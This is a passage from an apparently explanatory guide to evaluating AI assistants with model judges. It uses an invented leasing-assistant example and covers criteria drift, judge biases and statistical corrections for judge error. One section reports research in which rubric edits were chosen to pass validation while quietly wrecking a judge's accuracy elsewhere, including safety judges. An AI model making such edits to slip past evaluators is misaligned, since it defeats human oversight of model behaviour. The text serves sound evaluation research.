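| Candidate | Bad outputs failed | Good outputs failed | Alignment |
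|---|---|---|---|
| Code that searches for "human" | 3 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 0.55 |
| Judge told to fail any frustrated renter | 7 of 8 | 6 of 12 | 0.64 |
| Judge with the list of handoff rules | 6 of 8 | 1 of 12 | 0.82 |

EvalGen would keep the third. One weakness of its method is that a thumbs down applies to the whole output. If a conversation is bad only because of a wrong price, EvalGen marks down the handoff check for passing it, even though the handoff was fine.

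Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, both with a false failure rate of 39%. EvalGen used only 16 grades, while SPADE had all the labels. On 84 summaries of medical calls, both caught just 33% of the bad outputs. The 39% false failure rate is too high for most uses, though current models would probably write better checks than GPT-4 did.

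Nine practitioners then took part in a study of EvalGen, each using it for up to 40 minutes to check a prompt that extracted the names of well-known people and things from tweets. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. Participants were much more divided on whether the finished checks matched their grades, giving answers from 1 to 6 on a 7-point scale, with an average of 3.8. Four wanted to grade each criterion separately. Several found the judge prompts harder to trust than code, which they could read and edit.

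### Criteria drift

The main reason for the low ratings was *criteria drift*, a term Shankar and colleagues introduced in this study. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but were still working out those criteria as they graded.

Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted their existing ones. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they accepted those in which *most* entries were proper nouns. One of them also admitted to marking outputs as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades.

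The same thing could easily happen with handoffs. Suppose the expert starts with the rule that a renter who asks for a person must reach one, and fails the ninth conversation because the assistant only took a phone number. The twenty-fourth is similar, but the expert notices that it is 11 p.m. The office is closed, and the assistant has arranged a call for nine the next morning. The expert decides that this is good service and passes it. If the ninth conversation also took place at night, its label is now wrong, although nothing in the conversation has changed. (The example is invented for illustration.)

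*Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab et al., 2024) reports a similar problem at IBM, based on interviews with eight practitioners who were using a model to judge news headlines. Participants needed several rounds to refine their criteria, and one struggled because the tool required criteria before showing any headlines.

### Labels depend on a definition

Criteria drift makes it hard to treat labels as a fixed set of correct answers that a judge should reproduce. Shankar and colleagues question whether such a set exists. They don't expect more time to solve the problem, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see, and a new model or prompt will produce different outputs. They compare this to courts, where standards never fully settle because new cases keep arriving.

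A 40-minute study of an unfamiliar task can't show whether standards eventually stop changing. Some of the drift also came from vague wording. Participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted "#Nike" left out entirely and another accepted "Nike". Both got a check for the # character, which suited only the second participant. Writing the rule out in full would have fixed that. The definition of a missed handoff will probably change often in the first few dozen conversations and rarely after that, until the product changes.

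Labels are still useful as long as the team records which version of the definition they follow. When the definition changes, the expert should recheck every label it could affect, including those in the test set. Labelling the test set can also change the definition, so it is best to label all three sets before tuning and then check every label against the final wording. The expert shouldn't see the judge's verdicts while doing this.

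### When the judge and the expert disagree

Once the judge has run on the tuning set, the team reads the cases where it disagrees with the expert. The remedy depends on the cause. (The cases are invented for illustration.)

| Disagreement | Cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes a conversation in which the calendar tool failed | The judge never received the tool's error message | The judge's input |
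| Judge fails a renter who only asked for the office's phone number | The prompt doesn't cover this near miss | The prompt |
| Expert passed a renter who mentioned a lawyer | The expert missed the message | The label |
| Expert can't decide whether "never mind" cancels a request for a person | The rule is unclear | The definition, then every label it affects |

Hamel's Blog recommends reading some disagreements by hand before using an optimiser such as GEPA on the judge's prompt. An optimiser changes only the wording, so it can't correct a wrong label or supply a missing error message.

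Rechecking only the labels that the judge disagrees with biases the agreement rate upward. With only two verdicts, every label the expert changes turns a disagreement into an agreement. If the judge disagrees with the expert on 12 of 85 conversations and the expert changes four labels, agreement rises from 86% to 91% even though the judge hasn't improved. The judge and the expert may also have made the same mistake on some of the other 73 conversations. The expert should therefore recheck a mixture of agreements and disagreements without knowing which is which.

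A judge can agree perfectly with the expert even if the definition they share doesn't matter to renters. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends running judges on data from live experiments to see whether the version the judge scores higher also does better with users. If missed handoffs fall by half but just as many renters give up, the team may be counting the wrong thing.

### Edits that pass validation and do damage elsewhere

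After each disagreement, the team is tempted to add another sentence to the judge's prompt. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that such edits to the judge's written criteria, or rubric, can look good on the data used to check them and still make the judge much worse on other data. The paper calls this *rubric-induced preference drift*.

Their judges read two responses to the same request and chose the better one. Accuracy was the share of pairs in which the judge agreed with the human label, so guessing would score about 50%. Each test used two datasets. The *benchmark* represented the data on which a team validates its judge, and the *target* represented the data on which it then uses the judge. Ding and colleagues had a model rewrite the original rubric many times and searched for versions that did at least as well as the original on a validation sample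 from the benchmark but as badly as possible on the target. They then measured accuracy on 1,000 new pairs from each dataset.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, the main judge. The last column is a control in which the search optimized only benchmark accuracy, not the target.

| Benchmark and target | Benchmark: original → edited | Target: original → edited | Target: control |
|---|---|---|---|
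| Helpfulness: general requests, real-world requests | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 60.4% |
| Helpfulness: general requests, creative writing | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 58.2% |
| Safety: PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 85.0% |
| Safety: Anthropic's data, PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 65.1% |

In the third row, the judge improved by 2 percentage points on the benchmark but lost 27.9 on the target, where it ended up only slightly better than guessing. Yet in blind comparisons, both human and model reviewers tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. One reasonable-sounding edit told the judge to favour answers that get straight to the point, which made it reject an answer that people had preferred for offering several options.

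The usual safeguards didn't help much in the worst case. Adding correctly judged examples to the prompt reduced the loss from 27.9 points to 25.3, and a majority vote of three different judges reduced it to 25.7. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark made no difference in that case, although it reduced the loss on real-world requests from 9.5 points to 4.3.

The 27.9 points came from a search designed to do damage and guided by labelled target data. *When Rubrics Backfire*, the same work under another title, mentions the "seemingly natural" edits in its abstract but not the search. The control is closer to what an honest team would do, and its effect on the target ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 2.4. A judge that answers one narrow question may also be safer than one that rates overall helpfulness, because it has fewer criteria to trade off, but Ding and colleagues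 didn't test that.

A leasing team could still cause a smaller version of this by accident. Suppose it tunes its handoff judge on text messages and adds the rule "pass if the assistant resolved the request itself", which removes several false alarms. On phone calls about broken heating, the assistant often only reads out the repairs policy, but the judge counts this as resolving the request and now passes those calls. The team would never see the problem by testing on text messages alone. Ding and colleagues assumed that nobody could check the judge on the target data, but a leasing team can do so by labeling some phone calls as well as texts and testing the judge on both whenever the judge's prompt changes.

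## How closely model judges agree with people

A judge that agrees with the leasing expert on 85% of conversations is doing badly if two experts would agree on 98% of them, and very well if they would agree on 80%. Studies of model judges therefore usually measure how often people agree with each other as well as how often the judge agrees with them.

### The 2023 result

Model judges became popular after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. People and GPT-4 read two chatbots' answers to the same question and picked the better one. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties lowers these figures to 66% and 63%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) quotes 81% for human agreement, while *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang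 and colleagues, 2025) quotes 63%, so how reliable people seem depends on which figure a paper uses.

GPT-4's small lead doesn't mean that it judged better than a person. Suppose three experts label 100 conversations, agree on 80 of them and split two to one on the other 20. Two experts picked at random will agree on about 87, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees on a split conversation. A judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a random expert on about 93, which is more often than the experts agree with each other.

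The result also came from general chat, where people didn't need to know a company's policies to say which answer was better, and the judge always had two answers to compare. A handoff judge reads one conversation and applies a rule that depends on what the office wants. Agreement with specialists can be lower even when the judge compares two answers. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that experts agreed with the judge's overall preference 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

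### Agreement with experts

Two 2026 studies compare newer judges with experts on harder material. Fei and colleagues used runs by AI research agents, and *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, used AI safety research proposals. The table gives each study's best judge. The kappas for choices between two options are approximate and assume that each option wins half the time.

| Study | Task | Human labels | People with each other | Judge with people |
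|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Pick the better chat answer | About 3,000 votes | 81% (kappa 0.62) | 85% (kappa 0.70) |
| Fei and colleagues | Find which of 45 failure patterns a run contains | 50 runs | Kappa 0.85 | Kappa 0.75 |
| Baig and colleagues | Pick the better research proposal | 92 pairs | 77% (kappa 0.54) | 60% (kappa 0.20) |

Three experts labelled the same agent runs in five rounds, rewriting the categories between rounds. Their agreement figure of 0.85 comes from the last round, after they had practised, so two people new to the categories would probably agree less often.

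The judge of those runs, which could open the agent's files and run its code, found 80.7% of the failures the experts marked, and 85.4% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 5, given only the transcript, found 63.5% of the failures, and 70.2% of its flags were correct. The first judge also had a detailed rubric, so access to files may not explain the whole difference.

Model judges can differ from people on legal reasoning even when the people agree closely with each other. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people assess how models reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The three people disagreed in only 11 of 240 checks on whether a reasoning step was present. Their scores from 1 to 5 were within one point of each other 87–91% of the time, and all three ranked the experimental settings in the same order. The model judges were also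 consistent with one another, but their judgments followed a different pattern from the people's.

That study also shows why the choice of what to judge matters. People's scores for how comprehensive the reasoning was had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model had predicted the court's decision correctly. A judge could therefore match those scores perfectly without measuring whether the predictions were correct.

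None of these studies covers conversations between a business and its customers. The nearest evidence is the agreement of 0.517 that Li and colleagues found for open-ended conversations when they compared grading scales. A leasing team can't rely on any of these figures and will have to measure agreement itself.

### TASTE and the pairs on which people agree

TASTE shows how much work it can take to collect human labels that are good enough to compare a judge with. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 prompts that each described an AI safety problem. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them scored each proposal.

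At first the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When Baig and colleagues kept only the revised scores that a researcher was strongly confident in, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68%. Agreement stayed between 42% and 59% unless both the discussion and the filter were used.

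Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, for which they estimated human agreement at 77%. For most pairs, they had to combine scores from two different people, one for each proposal. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83% agreement.

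The models judged the pairs on which people were clearest, and they still did poorly. Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. The lowest score among the other models was about 41%, and all of their scores were within the range that guessing would produce. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were then among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap.

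A score below 50% may be bad luck, but it can also come from a consistent preference that experts don't share. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it got only about 4 right of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. On those 18, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the prompt more directly. The prompt appeared to drive 42% of the models' written justifications for these pairs, compared with 5% for the rest.

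The models were given the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. That instruction didn't work for the models, but removing the prompt from their input raised their accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. The sample is tiny, but a leasing team can easily try the same fix. If the handoff judge keeps reacting to the renter's spelling or the assistant's marketing copy, cutting that text from its input may work better than adding another instruction to ignore it.

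The researchers had about six minutes for each proposal before the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The labels also record the researchers' preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research. A low score on TASTE therefore shows that a model doesn't share those preferences, which isn't quite the same as having poor judgement.

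### Position bias

A judge comparing two answers may favour the first or the second because of its position. Showing the judge the same pair in both orders tests for this. A judge that prefers answer A should still prefer A after the swap.

Feng and colleagues did this in December 2025 with 650 questions and six answers to each, which gives 15 pairs per question. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they were much closer in quality. The table gives the share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order, including changes from a preference to a tie.

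| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The abstract says that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the result for GPT-5-Chat is much worse. The human row isn't a fair comparison, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people. It therefore includes ordinary disagreement between people, while each model was compared only with itself.

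These judges are about a year old or older, but newer ones still have the problem. On TASTE, swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose probabilities shifted most tended to score worst.

When a judge's verdict changes after the answers are swapped, the cause is sometimes randomness rather than position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a judge run at a setting that allows varied output gave the same verdict only 86% of the time when given the same input again. A team should therefore rerun some pairs without swapping them, to measure how much verdicts vary by chance.

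Feng and colleagues also checked whether a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For each question, they counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking of all six answers. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed an average of 4.1 changes out of 30. Most of these were needed because the model gave conflicting verdicts on 25% of the 15 pairs, which alone requires at least 3.75 changes. Circular preferences therefore seem to be uncommon.

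Having the judge write its criteria once per question and reuse them for every pair of answers reduced the inconsistency by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues think judges otherwise change their standards depending on the answers they are comparing. Combining the verdicts of three models also helped, but by only 2–4% on hard pairs. Letting copies of one model debate usually made the results worse.

A pass-or-fail judge that reads one conversation at a time avoids bias from the order in which replies are shown. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of a dental hygiene coach, scores each response in its own prompt for this reason. However, individual scores may not agree with direct comparisons. When Feng and colleagues turned Gemini 2.5 Pro's individual scores into preferences, they matched its direct comparisons on 68.5% of easy pairs and 32.5% of hard ones. A leasing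 team that wants to compare replies from two versions of its prompt can show the judge each pair in both orders and count a win only when it picks the same reply both times.

### Length and a judge's own writing

People often prefer longer answers for good reasons, so a judge that favors them isn't necessarily biased. A test for length bias has to add length without adding anything useful. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list, and added the reworded list above the original. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer 8.7% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred it 91.3% of the time.

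Those are old models, but judges still differ. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that all except Skywork preferred longer responses. The paper also warns that a single accuracy figure against human preferences can hide such differences. Two judges with the same score may make quite different mistakes, and a judge that favors longer responses will push a team towards a wordier assistant.

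You can test the handoff judge in a few minutes by taking some conversations in which the assistant missed a handoff, adding two polite sentences to its last reply, and running the judge again. The renter still hasn't reached a person, so no verdict should change.

A judge's preference for its own model's writing is harder to measure, because that model's answers might really be better. The usual test compares how often the judge picks its own model's answers with how often people pick them. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 favoured itself by about 10% and the Claude model by about 25%, but Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish whether the judges were biased. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes later research in which judges recognised their own text and favoured it. Further work linked this preference to how familiar the text was to the judge, so a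 judge could also favour another model's text if it reads like the judge's own.

A judge's preference for writing like its own matters most when a team changes the model inside its product. Suppose the old and new assistants each miss 40 handoffs in 1,000 conversations. If the judge catches 30 of the old assistant's failures but only 20 of the new one's, because the new one writes more like the judge, the new assistant will seem to have cut missed handoffs by a third. Hamel's Blog is probably right that a narrow pass-or-fail judge can use the same model as the assistant, but the team can check by having the expert label conversations from both versions and comparing the judge's true positive rate on each.

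### The alternative annotator test

Comparing a model's agreement rate with a human one doesn't settle how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It checks whether a model could replace one annotator without agreeing much less with the others than that annotator did. The test needs at least three people to have labelled the same set of at least 30 examples.

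1. Set aside one expert, say Ana. For each conversation, count how many of the other experts agree with Ana and how many agree with the judge.
2. Find the share of conversations in which the judge matches at least as many of the others as Ana does. Then find the share in which Ana matches at least as many as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the judge's share is greater than Ana's share minus a margin, ε.
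4. Do the same for every other expert, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The margin reflects the savings from using a model judge instead of human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, whose time is expensive, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

In an invented example of 100 conversations, the judge matches the other experts better than Ana on 8, Ana does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.88 and Ana's is 0.92. With a margin of 0.2, the judge's share has to exceed 0.92 − 0.2 = 0.72. The observed difference of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.045, which puts it (0.2 − 0.04) / 0.045, or roughly 3.6, standard errors inside the margin. The judge therefore succeeds against Ana, although it did slightly worse than she did.

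Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models. Models could sometimes replace the human annotators, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than the open ones. The result depended on the task and on the prompt, so a model that passes on one task may fail on another.

When a failure is rare, the test can pass a judge that never flags anything. Suppose the experts all agree on which 10 of 100 conversations contain a missed handoff. This judge ties with Ana on the 90 acceptable conversations and loses on the other 10, so its share is 0.90 and Ana's is 1.00. It passes comfortably because it only has to beat 0.80. With 40 missed handoffs, its share would be 0.60 and it would fail. A team using this test should therefore use a sample with plenty of failures and still check the true positive rate.

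The bigger obstacle for a leasing company is finding three experts. Many teams have only one, so they don't know how often a second expert would disagree. They could get a rough idea in an afternoon by having two colleagues each label 50 conversations without seeing the expert's answers.

### When several labels are defensible

Some disagreements will remain however carefully an evaluation is done. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) had people and models label 14 tendencies in legal thought. On five of these, two people agreed 76.4% to 81.2% of the time, and the models matched people best on the same five. On the two that divided people most, human agreement was 50.8% and 53.3%, and the models' agreement with people was 48.2% and 53.7%. We can learn very little about a model from a low score on those two, because people had not settled on an answer for it to match.

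An average over all 14 would hide this. A single "correct" label for each item would also hide it, since a majority vote of two to one produces the same label as a vote of three to none. *JudgeProfile* (2026) records every individual choice for 23 such cases, including ties and abstentions. Seven of its model judges, all from the DeepSeek and Gemma families, were unanimous on only two of the first 15 cases. In four of the others, one Gemma model was alone against the other six. A team choosing a judge could learn more from that pattern than from an overall score.

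When raters disagree, it helps to find out why. Baig and colleagues read the transcripts of their researchers' discussions and found that some disagreements were real differences of opinion about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal the first time. A second look fixes a misreading, but a difference of opinion may need a decision from whoever owns the product.

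Two leasing agents might disagree about the renter who asks for a person at 11 p.m. and gets a call arranged for nine the next morning, with one calling it a missed handoff and the other good service. The team can choose a rule and relabel, or it can mark the conversation as acceptable either way and leave it out of the judge's score. It should report how many conversations it leaves out, because dropping every hard one would make any judge look good. In the earlier example of three experts and 100 conversations, dropping the 20 that split the experts would leave perfect human agreement.

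### When the judge is right and the person is wrong

People also make plain mistakes, so when a judge disagrees with them, the judge is sometimes right. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's arguments for judgments that differed from their own, the people found the arguments reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their answer 34% of the time. Some of those changes may have been corrections, but others may just show that GPT-4 writes persuasively, because people saw its argument before they reconsidered.

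The same problem affects the audit of Apache emails by Dunivin and colleagues. The person who checked GPT-4o's labels read its stated reason for each one, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have made the checker more likely to agree with the model. If so, more of the labels were wrong than the audit found.

In a cleaner test, someone who took no part in the original labelling reads the conversation and the two verdicts, without knowing which came from the expert and which from the judge, and decides between them from the text alone. If the expert passed a conversation in which the renter mentioned a lawyer in the fourth message, the reviewer can find that message. For less obvious cases, the team can sometimes look at what happened next, such as whether the renter phoned the office the following morning to ask the same question.

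## Correcting a measured failure rate for judge errors

Suppose the handoff judge flags 600 of 2,000 new conversations. The team can't report that 30% of conversations contain a missed handoff, because some flags are false alarms and the judge has also missed some real failures. If the team knows how often the judge makes each mistake, it can work back to the true rate. (These figures and the other leasing figures below are invented for illustration.)

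A flag can come from a real failure that the judge caught or from an acceptable conversation that it flagged by mistake. With TPR and TNR for the true positive and true negative rates,

flagged rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

The judge in the earlier 100-trace table had a TPR of 0.70 and a TNR of 0.90, so the estimate is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.60, or about 33%.

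The raw rate is too low in this example, but with this judge it is too high whenever the true rate is below 25%, because false alarms then outnumber the failures the judge misses. If 3.1% of conversations contain a missed handoff, the judge will flag 11.9% of them, nearly four times the true rate.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. In its simulation of a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%, 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time. The Python library *judgy*, from Husain and Shankar's course, also corrects for judge errors and adds an interval. Both the paper and the library count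 a success as the positive class, so a team has to swap its two rates before using them.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The 33% depends on three measured rates, and each has its own sampling error. Lee and colleagues combine them. If F is the flagged rate, R is the corrected rate, n is the number of new traces, and the labelled set has f failures and a acceptable traces, then

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − R)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/a + R² × TPR(1 − TPR)/f] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

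With 2,000 new traces, 80 labelled passes and 20 labelled failures, the three terms in the square brackets are about 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.0012. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 20% to 47%. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, which moves the interval to about 21% to 49%.

The labelled set accounts for 94% of the variance, and its 20 failures alone account for about two-thirds. Running the judge on more conversations therefore barely reduces the variance.

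| New traces | Labelled failures | Labelled passes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 80 | 7.0 points | 20% to 47% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 80 | 6.8 points | 20% to 47% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 160 | 6.5 points | 21% to 46% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 80 | 5.7 points | 22% to 45% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 4.8 points | 24% to 43% |

Labelling 80 more failures reduces the standard error by 2.2 points, but labelling 80 more passes reduces it by only 0.5. The best mix of failures and passes depends on the judge and the failure rate, so Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first and using the results to plan the rest. In this example, the best set of 100 labels would include about 43 failures and give a standard error of 6.1 points.

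When failures are rare, labelled passes matter more because most flags are false alarms. At a true rate of 3.1%, the original labelled set gives an interval from zero to about 14%, which is too wide to track progress. The formula can also return a negative rate. If the judge flags only 8% of conversations, the estimate is −3%, so the measured TNR of 0.90 was probably too low or no longer applies.

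### When to ignore the judge

If the expert labelled 100 random conversations from the new batch and the team ignored the judge, the standard error at a true rate of 33% would be 4.7 points, lower than the 7.0 points from the correction with the same number of labels.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a smaller variance than estimating the failure rate directly from the same labels. If the judge has equal true positive and true negative rates, both must be at least about 85%. Even at 90%, the correction does better only when the failure rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

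The correction's main advantage is that a team can reuse the labelled test set it already has from building the judge. Each month, the team can apply the error rates measured on that set instead of asking the expert for another 100 labels. This is safe only as long as three assumptions hold.

### What has to stay the same

**The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on new data.** Suppose the assistant starts taking phone calls, and the judge's overall TPR falls from 0.70 to 0.50 because it misses more failures in speech. If the true failure rate is still 33%, the judge now flags 23% of conversations, and the correction, still using a TPR of 0.70, gives 22%. The team would think that missed handoffs had fallen by a third. The interval would not account for this error, because it covers only sampling error.

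**The correction assumes that the labels are right.** Suppose the company decides to accept next-morning calls when the office is closed, and three of the six failures that the judge missed involved such calls. Those three conversations are now acceptable, so the judge was right to pass them. Relabeling them changes the TPR to 14/17 and the TNR to 75/83, which lowers the estimated failure rate from 33% to 28%.

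**The judge does better than chance.** TPR + TNR must be greater than 1. The excess over 1 is *Youden's J*, the formula's denominator. For the leasing judge, J is 0.60, so an error of one point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by 1.7 points. If a new judge model has a J of 0.05, the same error moves it by 20 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

A team that can label some new conversations has a better option. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) presented in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measures the average gap between the judge and the expert on labelled cases, then adds that gap to the judge's average on the rest:

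estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled traces + (expert's rate − judge's rate on labelled traces)

Suppose the expert labels 100 random conversations from the 2,000 and finds 33 missed handoffs, while the judge flags 30 of the same 100. The judge's rate is 3 points too low, so if the judge flags 30% of the other 1,900, the corrected estimate is 33%.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts:

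estimate = expert's rate on labelled traces + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled traces − judge's rate on labelled traces)

At λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and at λ = 0 it does not use the judge. The software picks the λ that should give the smallest variance, which is about 0.6 for the leasing judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, even if the judge is biased.

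Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods. They proved that, with large samples and an imperfect judge, PPI has a smaller variance than the correction formula, and that PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as any other standard method for pass-or-fail labels. Their variance formulas give these results for the leasing example:

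| Method, with 100 new random labels | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 6.3 points | 21% to 46% |
| Expert's labels alone | 4.7 points | 24% to 43% |
| PPI | 4.2 points | 25% to 42% |
| PPI++ | 3.8 points | 26% to 41% |

PPI++ makes these 100 labels as informative as about 157 labels without a judge.

On real data, the judges were too weak to give narrower intervals than human labels alone. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict people's votes in three Chatbot Arena match-ups, with 40 to 50 human labels for each. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with the correction formula. The human labels alone would have given intervals of roughly 23 to 26 points by the usual formula for a proportion.

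*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb based on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. With many unlabelled traces, ρ² is also roughly the share of labels that PPI++ saves. The leasing judge has a ρ² of 0.38, just under the 0.4 threshold, when a third of conversations contain the failure, but only 0.10 when 3.1% do.

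The savings also have a theoretical limit. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that correcting a judge can't save more than half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. A good product can easily be more accurate than its judge. For example, an assistant that handles 96.9% of handoffs correctly is more accurate than the leasing judge, which would be right about 89% of the time on those conversations.

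### Old labels and new labels

PPI requires the labelled traces to be a random sample of the traffic being measured. The original 100-trace table doesn't qualify, because only 20% of its traces were failures. The judge flagged 22% of the 100 traces, so PPI would subtract 2 points from the new flagged rate of 30% and estimate 28%. The correction formula gives 33% from the same data. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, 33% is the better estimate, because a judge that flags too many conversations when failures are uncommon can flag too few when they are common.

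Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula, which was the only method in their simulation that stayed unbiased when the labelled set and the new data had different failure rates. Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++, but they assume that the labelled traces are a random sample of the new data. The correction formula therefore suits old labels or a set to which the team has added extra failures, while PPI++ suits new labels on a random sample.

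### Comparing two versions

A new version of an assistant can look better just because the judge catches fewer of its failures. The correction doesn't fix this if it uses the same judge error rates for both versions. Suppose both versions miss handoffs in 20% of conversations, but the judge's TPR is 0.70 on the old version and 0.50 on the new one.

| | True rate | Flagged rate | Corrected with the old error rates |
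|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| New assistant | 20% | 18% | 13% |

The raw rates show a false improvement of 4 points, and the correction enlarges it to almost 7 because it divides the difference by J.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

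Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each version and reporting the difference in J with an interval. The versions shouldn't share a correction if the interval excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe if it includes zero. On the maths questions, the interval included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost tied. A leasing team comparing two prompts should therefore label conversations from both, which doubles the expert's work.

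Judge scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scales, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a very consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. The risk was still present for pass-or-fail scores and Cohen's kappa.

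### When the judge changes

Changing the judge model means measuring its error rates again, even if the prompt stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in judges that graded essays, and each one altered how severely the judge graded. Agreement with human graders rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell from 4.5 to 4.6.

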